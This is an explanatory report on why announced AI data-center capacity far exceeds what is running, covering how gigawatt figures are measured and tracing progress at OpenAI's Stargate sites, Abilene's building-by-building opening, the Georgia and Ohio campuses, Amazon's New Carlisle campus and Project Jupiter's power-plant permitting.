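# The gap between announced and delivered AI data-center capacity

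## What a gigawatt of AI data-center capacity can mean

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of specialized chips that train and run AI systems. Companies and governments usually announce these sites by their electrical power, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts), and at any time far less capacity is running than they have announced. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, had over 4.6 GW under contract and over 1.7 GW active in the third quarter of 2026, according to *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). A year earlier, CoreWeave (2025) reported 2.9 GW under contract and about 590 MW active. Its active capacity nearly tripled over the year but was still well below the 2.9 GW it had under contract at the start.

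A gap between announced and delivered capacity can appear even when nothing has gone wrong. Companies sign contracts years before the buildings are ready, so a fast-growing company will always have contracted for more capacity than it operates. Other gaps are real shortfalls, because some projects are delayed, scaled down or abandoned. Still others exist only because the announced and delivered figures measure different things. Telling these apart requires some knowledge of the steps between announcing a data center and running chips in it, and of the several kinds of power that a "gigawatt" may refer to.

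Data-center capacity is usually measured in power because AI chips use so much of it in so little space. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a cabinet-sized rack of 72 Nvidia chips draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Removing that much heat requires liquid cooling inside the building and large chillers or cooling towers outside. A gigawatt is roughly the average electricity use of Seattle. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI data centers through satellite images, permits and company statements, and it produces most of the public measurements of them.

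### From press release to working chips

A project begins with land and a large-load request, an application to a utility or grid operator to connect a big user of electricity. The company can already put a gigawatt figure in a press release at that point, even though it may have no permits, equipment or tenant. The utility then studies the request, and the company signs a series of agreements, each committing it to more than the last.

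Capacity under agreement far exceeds current demand at Dominion Energy Virginia, which serves the largest data-center market in the world. Blackwell (2025), in *Data Center Forecasting*, counted 47 GW in total: 30.1 GW under engineering letters of authorization, which cover design work, 7.1 GW under construction letters, and 9.8 GW under electric service agreements, the actual contracts for supply. Dominion's data-center customers had a billed demand of 3.6 GW in 2024. Dominion does not expect their demand to pass 16.9 GW, the combined total of the construction letters and service agreements, until 2046. It therefore expects customers to use only a fraction of what they have signed for, and to increase their use slowly. The forecast relies on more than a decade of metered history, so it may prove too low if AI sites fill up faster than older data centers did. DiGangi (2026), in *Dominion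 sees $137M net income boost from rate increase*, reported that by October 2026 the pipeline had grown to 54.9 GW "in various stages of contracting", of which a little over 12 GW had service agreements.

Developers apply for permits next, or in parallel. Most data centers need an air-quality permit because their diesel backup generators pollute. The application usually gives the number and size of the generators, and often the number of buildings. Epoch AI's *Methodology* treats permits as among the most reliable sources on future plans, but warns that plans change. Crusoe, a data-center developer, cut its Goodnight campus in Texas from seven planned buildings to as few as three or four. Developers also have to order transformers, chillers, generators and sometimes gas turbines. Outsiders mostly learn of those orders when satellite images show the equipment beside the building.

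Then crews clear the land, put up steel, close the roof and install power and cooling. The result is a powered shell, a finished building with power and cooling but no chips. The developer often hands the shell to a tenant, who equips it. The site may be energized, meaning it can draw its stated power, before or after the handover, and a finished building can sit idle without a power supply. Chips go in last, although they and the equipment around them cost the most. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of a gigawatt of computing equipment at about $38 billion, of which $26 billion goes to servers and networks and $12 billion to everything else. A powered shell therefore represents about a third of the cost. The capacity is operational only when the chips are installed and doing work.

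Companies use the same words for different points on this path. Vantage, another developer, scheduled delivery of the first building of its campus in Shackelford County, Texas, for late 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) points out that "delivery" here meant handing the building to the tenant. When Oracle's Clay Magouyrk said in September 2026 that six buildings in nearby Abilene had been "delivered to the customer", he probably meant that the chips were working, because Oracle owns the chips there and rents them to OpenAI. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives the same interpretation. Both sites belong to Stargate, the $500 billion program of OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank.

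Vantage gave late 2026 as the date for the Shackelford building, while a Texas state filing puts the end of construction at February 15, 2027. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* adds six months for testing and installation, which puts full operation in August 2027. Some of the gap between the first two dates may be ordinary slippage, but the last six months depend only on whether one counts the building when construction ends or when it is fully operating. Analysts deciding which projects are firm enough to include in a forecast have to make the same choice for every site.

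### How long the work takes

Epoch AI counts construction time from the first visible land clearing or construction, and records when a site first operates and when it reaches 1 GW. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the time from the start of construction to 1 GW ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. All of these figures used projected end dates, because no AI data center had reached 1 GW by November 2025. The shortest was xAI's own projection of twelve months for its Colossus 2 site in Memphis. An Epoch AI newsletter (2025) gave the headline result as "2 years or less", and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* now reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operational in under two years.

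How long the Abilene campus took to build depends on whether completion means the first working building or a gigawatt of capacity across the site. Crews began clearing land at the end of May 2024, and the first building was working about 16 months later. Epoch AI estimates that the whole campus passed a gigawatt around November 2026, about 29 months after work began.

These durations exclude the time spent buying land, getting permits, and waiting for grid power before construction. The wait for grid power can be long enough that at least three of the seven American Stargate sites will run on their own gas plants, which Epoch AI expects to save time and raise costs. Where nobody has announced when a site will start operating, Epoch AI allows 150 days after the roof is finished for fitting out the interior and installing racks and networks, and postpones the date if cooling or power equipment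 has not appeared by then. That default seems sensible, but it means that some of the build times are partly estimated, and a site could look operational when work inside has stalled after the chillers arrived.

A site also opens in stages. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin to open in March 2026 and the whole campus in September 2027. It noted that companies often leave such stages out of their announcements. Even after a site opens, Blackwell found that cloud companies generally take three to five years to use all the power they requested, and colocation providers, which rent space to other firms, take five to seven.

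### Which power the figure refers to

A gigawatt of facility power supplies only about 410 MW to AI chips, based on Epoch AI's estimates for a site full of recent Nvidia chips. Epoch estimates that servers draw 1.53 times the power of the AI chips inside them, because they also contain ordinary processors, memory and networking. IT power, which also covers switches and management computers, is an estimated 1.14 times server power. Facility power, which adds cooling, lighting and conversion losses, is an estimated 1.4 times IT power. Facility power is therefore about 2.44 times chip power, and a gigawatt of it supports about 710 MW of IT equipment, including the chips.

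The last of those factors, the ratio of facility power to IT power, matters most for reading announcements. Engineers call this ratio "power usage effectiveness", or PUE, and normally average it over a year. Converting capacity requires the peak ratio, on the hottest day at full load, which is a little higher. Epoch AI assumes a peak ratio of 1.2 for hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence for a site. Google reported a yearly average of 1.09 for 2025, so using that figure to convert capacity would probably overstate the share left for computing.

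Shackelford County gives a simple case. Vantage reports 1.4 GW of IT power there. Epoch AI converts this to about 2 GW of facility power, a ratio of roughly 1.43, because Texas summers are hot and the closed-loop cooling saves water at the price of extra electricity:

1.4 GW of IT power × 1.43 ≈ 2.0 GW of facility power

Abilene can be built up from its eight buildings, each with 103 MW of IT power and, on Epoch AI's preferred estimate, 147 MW of facility power:

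8 × 103 MW = 824 MW of IT power
8 × 147 MW = 1,176 MW, or about 1.2 GW, of facility power

Crusoe, which built the Abilene site, plans for 1.2 GW, while a tracker lists 824 MW. Both figures describe the same finished campus, but the first is facility power and the second is IT power, so the 376 MW difference is not undelivered capacity. Abilene is a gigawatt site only when measured by facility power. Converting between the two measures is also imprecise. Abilene is about as well documented as these sites get, yet the six estimates of its facility power range from 139 to 190 MW per building, or 1.1 to 1.5 GW for the campus.

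Companies report capacity in different ways. When Epoch AI tried to add up the reported figures for the Stargate sites, it found that some gave IT power and others facility power. Some figures instead give the size of the grid connection, which can differ from the power of the data center. Abilene has a 200 MW substation, a 1 GW substation and gas turbines on site, and none of these ratings alone gives the data center's power. Other figures give contracted power, which the customer may not be able to use at every hour. OpenAI's 3.2 GW contract for a site near Savannah, Georgia, includes 1 GW of "flexible demand response", according to *Southern Co. contracted large load rises to 17 GW* (Lutz, 2026). In effect, OpenAI has agreed to use up to 1 GW less when demand on the grid peaks, so it can count on only 2.2 GW at all times.

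Actual power draw is lower still. The 96 sites that Epoch AI covers have 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power, but idle time and maintenance keep average consumption at 60–80% of capacity, which would be around 12 to 16 GW. Blackwell gives an industry load factor of about 90%. The two figures can be consistent because a load factor compares a customer's average use with that customer's own peak, which may be well below what the site could draw.

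### How much computing a gigawatt supports

AI developers use power to run computations, and the amount of computing a gigawatt supports keeps changing. Computing capacity is commonly measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a standard model a few years ago) that would match a site's capacity. Epoch AI calculates this by multiplying the number of chips by the peak number of 8-bit operations each can do per second, then dividing by the H100's peak of 1.979 quadrillion.

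Dividing a site's H100-equivalents by its IT power gives its computing capacity per megawatt. Abilene has 1,019,000 H100-equivalents on 824 MW, or about 1,240 per megawatt. Epoch AI projects 3,623,000 on 1,400 MW for Shackelford, or about 2,590 per megawatt. Shackelford's figure is higher because the site should be filled with Nvidia's next generation of chips. The same calculation works for other sites, using figures from Epoch AI's directory and its *Google Omaha*.

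| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents (thousands) | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon) | 1,037 | 818 | 790 |
| Omaha, Nebraska (Google), 2026 | 237 | 199 | 840 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis (SpaceXAI) | 946 | 1,112 | 1,180 |
| Abilene, Texas (Oracle) | 824 | 1,019 | 1,240 |
| Omaha, projected for 2028 | 395 | 904 | 2,290 |
| Shackelford, Texas (Oracle), projected for 2028 | 1,400 | 3,623 | 2,590 |

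New Carlisle is the largest known AI data center by power, but two smaller sites have more computing. Computing per megawatt more than triples between the top and bottom rows. It also varies within a single campus. The projection for Shackelford works out to about 2,200 per megawatt in the first five buildings and close to 3,000 in the last five, which are due to open in 2028.

These numbers are less reliable than the power figures they are derived from. They use the chips' theoretical peak speed, not the useful work done, and when the hardware is undisclosed, Epoch AI infers it from what the owner was buying about a quarter earlier. Projections are even less reliable. In April 2026, Epoch AI extrapolated from the general trend in chip efficiency to project 4.2 million H100-equivalents for Shackelford. By July, it had lowered its estimate to 3.6 million, though the planned power had not changed.

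According to Epoch AI, the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months, and the record for computing capacity every seven. Those rates imply that computing capacity per megawatt at the frontier doubles in a little under two years. A site that opens a year late, filled with the chips then on sale, might therefore hold some 40% more computing capacity than its builders promised, although its customers will have gone without it for a year. A shortfall in gigawatts thus does not translate directly into a shortfall in computing capacity, and two announcements of "one gigawatt" with opening dates two years apart promise very different amounts of it.

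Before comparing any gigawatt figure with another, it helps to ask the following.

| Question | How much the answer can matter |
|---|---|
| Is it IT power or facility power? | Abilene is 0.82 GW or 1.2 GW |
| What stage has the project reached? | Dominion had 47 GW under contract and 3.6 GW of billed demand |
| Does the date refer to a finished building or to working chips? | About six months' difference |
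| Is it the first phase or the whole campus? | Eighteen months apart in the forecast for Fairwater |
| Can the site draw all of it at peak hours? | 1 GW of OpenAI's 3.2 GW in Georgia is flexible |
| Is it capacity or average consumption? | Average use is typically 60–80% of capacity |
| Which chips will it hold? | From about 790 to 2,590 H100-equivalents per megawatt |

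## Stargate: ten gigawatts announced and what is running

OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced Stargate at the White House in January 2025, promising to put $500 billion into 10 GW of American AI data centers within four years. In April 2026, OpenAI said it had passed 10 GW, but it was counting capacity it had secured, most of it for later years. At that point only two buildings were running at Stargate's first campus, in Abilene, with about 0.3 GW of facility power between them, and nothing was running at the other six sites. The original deadline is still about two years away, and the best evidence on whether Stargate will meet it is how quickly the sites have added working capacity so far.

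### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI's description of the promise changed as the total grew. In July 2025, OpenAI recalled a commitment "to invest $500 billion into 10 gigawatts of AI infrastructure" (*Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle*). In September, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it expected to finish "securing" the full amount by the end of the year. By April 2026, OpenAI was describing the original promise as "securing" 10 GW by 2029 (*Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age*). Investing in infrastructure suggests building it, but a company can secure capacity by signing a contract.

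Most of the capacity OpenAI added in its final step to 10 GW was clearly contracted, not newly built. OpenAI said in a post that it had added more than 3 GW in 90 days, which is too little time to build that much. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal years ahead of schedule* described the addition as contracted capacity, 2 GW of it from Amazon. Some of Amazon's share may already have been running for other customers. OpenAI gave no figure for running capacity, although it wrote in the same post that "what matters is capacity coming online at scale, on time".

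The September 2025 total is also hard to reconstruct. OpenAI said that three new Oracle sites and a possible 600 MW expansion near Abilene would provide over 5.5 GW, and that two SoftBank sites could reach 1.5 GW within 18 months. Those add up to more than 7 GW, yet OpenAI put the total planned capacity at "nearly 7 gigawatts" including the existing Abilene site and the CoreWeave projects. OpenAI published no breakdown, but it may have mixed IT power with facility power or counted only part of some sites.

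OpenAI probably missed its own end-of-2025 date for securing the 10 GW. If it already had 10 GW in late January 2026 and added a little over 3 GW by late April, its total would have been above 13 GW, and it is unlikely that it would have announced only that it had passed 10. A delay of a few months in signing contracts matters little against a 2029 deadline, but it shows that even the secured total grew more slowly than OpenAI had forecast seven months earlier.

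In April 2026, Epoch AI put the total for the seven American Stargate sites at over 9 GW of facility power. About 3% of that was running when OpenAI made its 10 GW statement. Dividing Abilene's running capacity by OpenAI's 10 GW would not give a completion rate, because the 10 GW includes capacity outside the Stargate sites, such as Amazon's.

### Abilene, building by building

All the capacity known to be running at the seven sites is at Abilene, where crews began clearing land eight months before the Stargate announcement. The campus has eight buildings with 103 MW of IT power each, and Epoch AI dates their opening as follows.

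| Date | Buildings working | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents (thousands) | Main evidence for the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 26, 2025 | 1 | 103 | 127 | Crusoe's announcement and a satellite image |
| December 24, 2025 | 2 | 206 | 255 | Completion date in a state filing |
| May 23, 2026 | 4 | 412 | 509 | Estimate from images and a post by Oracle |
| September 10, 2026 | 6 | 618 | 764 | Oracle's statement on an earnings call |
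| November 1, 2026 | 8 | 824 | 1,019 | Estimate from images |

The first building was on time. A filing listed its interior work as due in September 2025, and Oracle had been delivering racks of chips since June, so the building could start operating almost as soon as the interior was finished. Crusoe announced on September 30 that the first phase, the first two buildings, was "live". Cleanview, a company that tracks data centers and power plants, took this to mean that both were operational. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More Than Its Competitors'* reports an interval of 12 months from the first vertical construction to operation, the shortest the company has measured. Epoch AI counted only the first building as operational because trucks and construction equipment were still around the second.

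Epoch AI took the second building's completion date from the filing, so its timeline cannot show whether the builders met that date. The images are consistent with the date, since the building was visibly unfinished in late September and looked as complete as its neighbor by January 15.

The third and fourth buildings fell behind schedule. Cleanview found that construction began in March 2025 and that the building permits gave a completion date of March 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the buildings were operating by May 23, but Cleanview, citing a Crusoe press release, reported that they were still not online in June. They were therefore at least two months late by Epoch AI's estimate and about three by Cleanview's report. Neither source has a record of the day the chips started running.

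Construction of the third and fourth buildings may have finished on time. Both looked complete from above on March 24, although fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the two working buildings. Permit dates cover only construction, not the wait for working chips that follows. That wait was short at the first building because the racks had arrived early. Something inside the third and fourth buildings probably caused their longer wait.

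Epoch AI's own count was also wrong at Abilene. Its report of April 17, 2026 put the site's running capacity at 0.6 GW, assuming that four buildings were working. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational there. Epoch AI cut its estimate to two buildings that day and moved the date for four from April 1 to late May, according to its *Changelog*. The correction halved the estimate, because the 0.6 GW was facility power and Oracle's 200 MW was IT power, which converts to about 300 MW of facility power.

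Epoch AI is probably the most careful public source on these sites. Its April error involved the stage that is hardest to see in satellite images, the fitting-out after the chillers are in place. In the same revision, it moved its estimate for the seventh and eighth buildings from July to November.

Epoch AI's current figure of 824 MW depends on that November estimate. Epoch AI reasoned that Building 8 looked roughly the same in March 2026 as Building 3 had the previous September, and that Building 3 opened seven months later, in April. But elsewhere in the same timeline, Epoch AI dates Building 3's opening to late May, eight months after the September image. With that interval, Building 8 would open in late November. Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings on its September call, and Epoch AI cites no confirmation from any of the companies that they have opened. The best-supported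 figure for Abilene is therefore 618 MW of IT power, or about 0.9 GW of facility power. Abilene could plausibly reach the full 824 MW by the end of 2026.

According to Cleanview, *The Information* reported that Abilene went offline for days at a time in its first winter because of problems with power and cooling equipment. Even so, OpenAI said in April 2026 that it had trained its GPT-5.5 model at the unfinished campus, and if Oracle's post was right, it used only two of the eight buildings.

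### The six other Stargate sites

None of the other six sites had any capacity running in April 2026. The table gives the most recent observation of each site and its planned facility power from Epoch AI's April report.

| Site | Planned facility power (GW) | Latest observation | Projected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | Construction well under way, October 2026; full gas plant permitted in November | Late 2028 |
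| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | Under construction, September 2026 | Late 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Foundations for the first building, March 2026 | Late 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Foundations, February 2026 | Late 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | First building framed in March 2026; no power online in July | Late 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 | Some land cleared, February 2026 | Unknown |

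The companies and outside observers have disagreed about the schedules for the two Texas sites, which are the furthest along. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction sites* summarizes estimates that SynMax, a satellite-image analysis company, gave the *Financial Times*. Images of Shackelford from early April 2026 showed six cleared plots, with building work on only one. SynMax thought Vantage, the developer, could possibly deliver one building by the end of the year, but that 2027 was more realistic. At Milam, SynMax saw a single building under construction and called progress slow.

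All three companies denied any delay. OpenAI said its build-out was "on schedule", Oracle said each data center it was developing for OpenAI was "moving forward on time", and SB Energy, the SoftBank subsidiary building Milam, said the site was on pace to be among the fastest of its kind ever delivered. None of the statements quoted by Tom's Hardware included a date or a number of megawatts. They could be accurate under schedules set in private contracts, which outsiders can't check.

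The state filing for Shackelford supports SynMax, since it has construction of the first building ending a few months after the handover date Vantage had advertised. Vantage had promised only the first of ten buildings for the second half of 2026, but Tom's Hardware gives that as the delivery date for the whole 1.4 GW campus, which makes the delay look larger than it is. SynMax may also have slightly understated progress at the site, since Epoch AI saw steel going up on three buildings in an image from April 14. Epoch AI expects half the campus to be operational by March 2028 and the tenth building that November.

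Power was a bigger uncertainty at Shackelford until recently. The campus will run on its own gas engines, and for most of 2026 its permit covered 210 engines with 709 MW of capacity. Each building needs about 200 MW, including 140 MW of IT power, so that was enough for three buildings with little in reserve. On November 19, Texas issued a replacement permit for 620 engines and 2,582 MW, as Thomas (2026) reported in Cleanview's newsletter. The state had just resumed approving such plants after a two-month pause. The timing also mattered because governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January, campaigned on pausing data-center permits but has said she cannot stop projects that already hold them. VoltaGrid, which will run the plant, still has to install the engines, but the fourth building probably won't need them until early 2028.

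According to a state filing, the first building at Milam was due by October 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* listed no power online in July and projects full operation for the end of 2028. Epoch AI based that projection on other sites rather than the builders' own schedule. Those sites typically took 2 to 2.5 years to go from land clearing to a gigawatt, which pointed to the start of 2028 for Milam. Epoch AI then added a year because delays are more common than early finishes. In September 2025, OpenAI had said that Milam and Lordstown could together reach 1.5 GW in 18 months, or by about March 2027. If Epoch AI's projection is right, reaching 1.5 GW will take nearly two years longer.

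Lordstown has fallen furthest behind its announcement. OpenAI said in September 2025 that SoftBank had broken ground there on a data center "on track to be operational next year". Five months later, Epoch AI could see some cleared land but no large-scale data-center construction. The site is mainly a factory where SoftBank and the electronics manufacturer Foxconn will make AI servers and other data-center equipment. The town has since banned future data centers, although it is unclear whether the ban affects this one.

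The Michigan and Wisconsin campuses started later, and both will take power from the grid. DTE Energy, the local utility, will supply all of the Michigan site's electricity, backed by batteries that the project is paying for. Some residents oppose the campus. Vantage is also the developer in Wisconsin, where it plans to get 70% of the site's power from solar, wind and battery storage. The New Mexico campus was still under construction in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*.

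To finish all seven sites by the end of 2028, the builders would have to bring about 8 GW of facility power online in the 26 months after November 2026, or roughly 0.3 GW a month. Abilene added about 1 GW in the 13 months between the opening of its first building and the estimated opening of its last, or 0.08 GW a month. The program therefore has to go about four times as fast as Abilene, but because several large sites would be opening buildings at the same time, each could go somewhat more slowly than Abilene and still finish on time. Meeting the schedule is harder because so much of the work falls in the last year. Shackelford should have only three buildings working by the end of 2027, and a delay of a few months at several sites would push gigawatts of capacity into 2029.

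### Georgia and southern Ohio

OpenAI has announced two more campuses, each larger than any of the seven. It did not use the Stargate name for either, but both count toward the capacity it has promised to run in the United States.

The first is Project Camellia, near Savannah, Georgia. OpenAI said in *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (July 2026) that it was contracting with Georgia Power for 3.2 GW, to arrive in phases between 2028 and 2032. It also said that significant work remained on the design, phasing, financing and operating model, so the project was not yet firm.

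The power contract is now settled. In August, *OpenAI forced to delay plans for $20B data center in Georgia* (Skibell, 2026) reported that Georgia Power had postponed the start of the agreement because state regulators were about to object. The 12-day delay had no obvious effect on construction, and the power supply does not begin until 2028. On August 26, staff of the Georgia Public Service Commission (2026) wrote that they did not object, after Georgia Power agreed not to charge smaller customers for any shortfall if a data center ends its contract early. According to the Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Data Center Moves Forward*, the contract took effect with its terms "entirely redacted". Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much OpenAI would have to pay to end the contract early, which would be one of the better guides to how firm the 3.2 GW commitment is. A Georgia Power spokesman told the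 Herald that the project was still in its early stages.

County approval is further behind. On November 17, commissioners approved a preliminary site plan, the second of three reviews (Van Brimmer, 2026, *Site plan for giant OpenAI data center approved on Georgia coast*). OpenAI had changed the layout from four buildings to six without adding floor space. Crews are preparing the site, and construction should begin in early 2027. Opponents have filed three lawsuits. The commissioners postponed until January a decision on a moratorium, which would apply only to future projects.

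The reported price of $20 billion is low for 3.2 GW. Cleanview puts the typical cost of a powered shell at $9–11 billion per gigawatt, so 3.2 GW would cost around $30 billion before any chips. The $20 billion may cover only the early phases.

The second new campus is at a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, southern Ohio. In August, OpenAI (2026) announced a 20-year lease there for about 8 GW of IT power, more than the seven Stargate sites combined. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*, described the site as 10 GW, the amount of new energy infrastructure planned for it. SB Energy will build and own the campus. The first 800 MW should be available in 2028, largely on existing power lines, and the rest will need new power plants and transmission lines through 2032.

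OpenAI will start paying for those 8 GW only as SB Energy completes capacity, and it wrote that development depends on infrastructure, permits, environmental reviews and financing. Pike County (2026) published draft terms on November 18 and was still inviting public comment before reaching a final agreement with SB Energy. The draft allows up to 17 buildings, which works out to about 470 MW of IT power each, over four times the size of those at Abilene. SB Energy would owe $120 million in early payments by September 2029, whether or not any building is operating, and annual payments only for buildings it completes. The early payments give some idea of what SB Energy would lose by stopping, and they are small beside the $33 billion it plans to spend on a power plant for the site.

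With Georgia and Ohio included, the announced facility power at OpenAI's named American sites rose from about 9 GW in April 2026 to about 22 GW in August. Abilene grew from 0.3 GW in April to between 0.9 and 1.2 GW in November. But undelivered capacity grew by far more, and OpenAI expects almost none of that increase to be delivered before 2028.

### Amazon's campus in New Carlisle

Amazon's competing project, a campus for the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, offers a rough test of whether Stargate has been slow or whether sites of this size take this long. Amazon began building it around the same time Crusoe started on Abilene. According to Cleanview, Amazon had finished the first 500 MW by June 2025, before Abilene had a complete building, and passed 1 GW in March 2026.

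Cleanview says Amazon's gigawatt was five times Abilene's capacity at the time. That ratio is right if the gigawatt is IT power, since Abilene then had 206 MW of it. If the gigawatt is facility power, Abilene's comparable figure is about 300 MW and the ratio is closer to three and a half.

New Carlisle's lead over Abilene was smaller in computing capacity than in power, because Abilene's chips do more computing per megawatt. The six Abilene buildings that Oracle had delivered by September hold an estimated 764,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 818,000 at New Carlisle, so Abilene is ahead only if at least one of its last two buildings is operating.

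Cleanview attributes the difference largely to power. New Carlisle runs on the grid, while Stargate's partners chose to build their own generation to avoid waiting for a grid connection. Crusoe applied for a permit to build a 360 MW gas plant at Abilene five months before the Stargate announcement. Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, has put the company's cost at $19.2 billion per gigawatt including the gas plants, around twice the price of a typical powered shell.

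It may also have made Abilene slower, but that is less clear. The on-site plant looked complete in Epoch AI's image of March 24, 2026, two months before the third and fourth buildings are thought to have started operating, so a shortage of generating equipment does not obviously explain why they were late. The builders' experience also differed, since Amazon has been building data centers for many years and Crusoe had never built a large one before Abilene. New Carlisle also does not show that Stargate could have had grid power sooner at the sites it chose. Cleanview notes that the wait for a connection in Northern Virginia had grown from two years to as many as seven.

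The comparison shows that a gigawatt campus could open in under two years from a similar starting date, and that OpenAI's partners took longer. They are now relying far more on their own power generation than they did at Abilene, with 6.8 GW planned across the Stargate sites. It will use engines and fuel cells that nobody has yet run at that scale for a data center.

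## Project Jupiter in New Mexico: a campus waiting for its power supply

The Stargate campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, known as Project Jupiter, has a tenant, financing and buildings, but no electricity to run them. As of mid-October 2026, developers had not started building its power plant (Gentin, 2026, *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues*). A long delay would matter well beyond New Mexico because Epoch AI projects that the campus will hold about 5.1 million H100-equivalents in the fourth quarter of 2028, five times Abilene's full capacity.

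### How a financed campus can lack power

Oracle will rent the campus and run it for OpenAI. The developers, Stack Infrastructure and BorderPlex Digital Assets, have talked of investing up to $165 billion in four buildings on 1,400 acres, according to *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (Stan, 2026). Stack belongs to Blue Owl, an asset manager with about $3 billion of equity in the project. Under the contract, Oracle is responsible for securing power, a source told Reuters (*Oracle triggers 'force majeure' on data centre project over power delays*, BNN Bloomberg, 2026). Stack can therefore finish the buildings on schedule and hand them over before Oracle has the power to run them.

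Oracle needs a state air-quality permit for the power plant, then the plant itself, then gas to fuel it. The gas is due to come through a new pipeline, which requires federal approval and a route across state-controlled land. Crews can construct the data-center buildings without waiting for any of this.

The Stargate partners chose on-site power at Jupiter instead of waiting for a utility. They now have to wait for air regulators, a pipeline company and a landowner, and any one of the three can delay the whole campus.

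### The turbine plan and the 250-ton limit

The first plan was for two gas plants. In November 2025, a company called Acoma applied for permits for an east and a west plant with 41 simple-cycle turbines between them, according to the Albuquerque Journal. Acoma projected that one plant would emit 248.90 tons of nitrogen oxides a year and the other 249.97 tons. At 250 tons, a plant of this kind becomes a "major" source of pollution and faces stricter requirements. The second figure is 60 pounds a year below that threshold. Together, the plants would have emitted 498.87 tons a year, almost twice the threshold.

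Colin Cox, a lawyer at the Center for Biological Diversity, argued that the developers had split one plant in two to avoid monitoring its real effect on air quality (KANW, 2025). He also told Microgrid Knowledge that turbines with the same owner should count as one source even if a strip of land separates them (*Gas-fired microgrid for Project Jupiter data center campus draws ire of environmentalists*). His case looks strong, since one company applied for both plants and both would have served one campus. But the objection came from an environmental group, and there is no public sign that the state adopted it. The New Mexico Environment Department did decide to hold a public hearing on the permits, according to News From The States.

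### Fuel cells and a new permit application

*Oracle changes power plan for Project Jupiter data center to lower emissions* (Lopez, 2026) reports that Oracle said on June 3, 2026, that it had applied to use Bloom Energy fuel cells in place of the turbines and diesel generators. The plant would have a capacity of about 2.45 GW. Fuel cells turn natural gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it, so they produce much less nitrogen oxide. The New Mexico Environment Department's *NSR Permit No. 10883* lists nitrogen oxide emissions of 37.2 tons a year, about 93% less than for the two turbine plants and far below 250 tons, even with the whole plant counted as a single source.

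Fuel cells reduce greenhouse gas emissions much less, because they still run on natural gas. The permit document lists emissions of 8.8 million tons a year. D'Ammassa (2026), in *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park*, reported a projection of 10.1 million tons, about twice Albuquerque's annual emissions. The article also reported strong opposition from lawmakers and community groups.

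In October, Oracle and its partner Yucca Growth Infrastructure proposed a revised design. Their press release, WebWire's *Project Jupiter Microgrid Cuts Permitted Emissions by 35%, Including Greenhouse Gases*, puts the saving at more than 3 million tons of greenhouse gas a year. Carbon dioxide emissions depend almost entirely on how much gas the plant burns, so the new permit would probably allow it to burn about a third less. Better efficiency could account for some of that reduction but probably not all, so the revision may also reduce how much electricity the plant can produce in a year. Epoch AI puts the campus's facility power at about 2.2 GW, so the original design's 2.45 GW already left only about 11% in reserve.

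The air quality permit has moved slowly. Regulators had scheduled the hearing for October 19. On August 23, the state Supreme Court halted the process (Davis, 2026, *Project Jupiter air quality permit process paused*). Less than four weeks later, on September 17, the court lifted the stay unanimously and denied an environmental group's challenge (Salas, 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*).

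During the technical review, Environment Department staff noticed that some estimated pollutant concentrations had doubled in recent modeling of the fuel-cell plant, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026). Oracle and Yucca announced their redesign the day after that story appeared, which gave the department new figures to check. Two weeks later, Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026) called the schedule unrealistic and reported that neither the department nor the hearing officer would rule on it.

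Gentin (2026) reports in *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* that by November 5 the state and the developers had jointly asked to postpone the hearing. The developers had never sought a delay before. They have more to lose from waiting than anyone else involved, so they probably thought the application needed more work.

### The pipeline

Transwestern, a subsidiary of the pipeline company Energy Transfer, plans to bring in the gas through Green Chile, a 17.77-mile, 24-inch line. It applied to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) on January 29, 2026, according to the Federal Register (2026). The line could carry up to 400 million cubic feet a day, roughly 0.4% of production in the lower 48 states. It would cost about $60 million, less than 0.1% of the investment the developers have talked about for the campus.

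Transwestern chose a quick procedure under which the line would have been approved automatically if nobody protested by April 13, according to PolicyRisk's *Gas Pipeline Rush* (2026). The line evidently did not get automatic approval, because on July 24 FERC published its *Notice of Schedule for the Preparation of an Environmental Assessment* (2026).

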